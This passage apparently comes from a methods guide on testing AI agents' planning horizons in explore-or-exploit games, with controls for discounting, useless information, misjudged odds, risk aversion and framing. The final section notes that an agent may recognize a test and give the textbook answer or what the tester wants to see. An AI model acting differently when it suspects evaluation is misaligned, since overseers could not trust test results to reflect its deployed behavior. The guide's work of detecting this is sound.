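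As a control, the tester should guarantee the payoff of every later step in advance and check that the agent believes the guarantee. The tester can also measure γ without any exploration, by offering the agent a choice between 1 point now and a larger guaranteed amount ten steps later. An agent with γ = 0.9 should wait only if the later amount is more than about 2.87 points. If the agent seems patient in this choice but not in the exploration test, something other than discounting is affecting its exploration.

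### Paying for information that has no use

Some people choose the more informative option even when the information can't help them. Nussenbaum and Daw (2024), in *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning*, tested this with a version of the Horizon Task in which 163 adults picked apples from two trees and made either one free choice or four. In half of the games, players saw what both trees would have given them whichever one they chose, so they had no reason to give up a better apple to learn about the other tree.

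Players chose the less-known tree less often in these games than in ordinary ones, as they should. But they still chose it more often when they had four choices than when they had one, and this effect of the horizon was not clearly weaker than in ordinary games.

Nussenbaum and Daw favor the explanation that people learn less from results they only observe. On average, an apple from the tree they had not chosen influenced their next choice about 77% as much as one from the tree they had chosen. People who learned more from the unchosen tree also distinguished more between the two kinds of game. Choosing the less-known tree may therefore have been partly reasonable, because players would learn more that way. Players may also have taken more risks when they had more choices, or followed a rule of exploring in long games.

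A tester can apply the same control to the running example by revealing the uncertain option's type after the first step, whatever the agent does. An agent that tries the option then gives up 0.4 and learns nothing extra, so an agent that values information only for its use should not try it at any N. If the agent still explores more in longer games, the tester should not count that increase as evidence of planning. Games with N = 0 provide another check, because the agent has no later step on which to use what it learns.

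### Misjudged odds and borrowed caution

An agent may still misjudge the odds after being told them, because it may not believe what it is told. The tester can ask for the agent's own estimate before each choice and use that to predict when it should begin. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) supports this approach: when language models decided whether to accept contracts, their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. If a model gives the uncertain option a 0.05 chance of being good and begins at 19, it has misjudged the odds but has not discounted the future.

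The same study found that every model was risk-averse, as people typically are. A model trained on human writing may have learned this caution from it, though the similarity alone doesn't prove that. Risk aversion can look like a short horizon because the trial usually fails. With nine later uses, an agent that doesn't discount future rewards gains 5 one time in ten and loses 0.5 the other nine times.

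To control for this, the tester can offer a lottery that has the same gains, losses and odds but settles immediately. An agent that refuses the lottery is avoiding risk, since there is no delay to discount. If it accepts the lottery but refuses the trial, its horizon becomes a more likely explanation.

Changing the story can show whether the agent is copying a familiar human response. The tester might present the same numbers as a medical trial, a choice of software and a pair of unlabeled buttons, and state each time that only the points matter. If the agent refuses to explore at any N in the medical version but explores from N = 9 in the button version, the wording has changed its behavior, because the horizons are the same in both.

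### Agents that recognize the test

An agent may also notice that it is taking a test. The running example is a textbook problem, so a language model may give the textbook answer without using the same reasoning in its ordinary work. It might also choose what it thinks the tester wants to see. Unusual payoffs make a memorized answer less useful, but they don't hide that this is a test.

A better control is to put the same decision inside ordinary work. For example, a coding agent could spend resources on a diagnostic that reveals which of two tools is faster, and the tester could vary how many later jobs will use the tool. If the agent's switching point differs from the one in the artificial game, the game's result may not apply to deployment. The tester can also compare switching points between runs where the agent is told it is in a test and runs where it is not told.

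An agent that suspects a test may appear to have a shorter horizon, even if it isn't trying to impress anyone, because it may doubt that the promised later steps will happen. If an undiscounted agent thinks there is an even chance that the game will end right after the first step, it will begin exploring when games are 17 steps long instead of 9. The tester can rule this out by running every game to its stated length and letting the agent see this in practice games before recording any choices.
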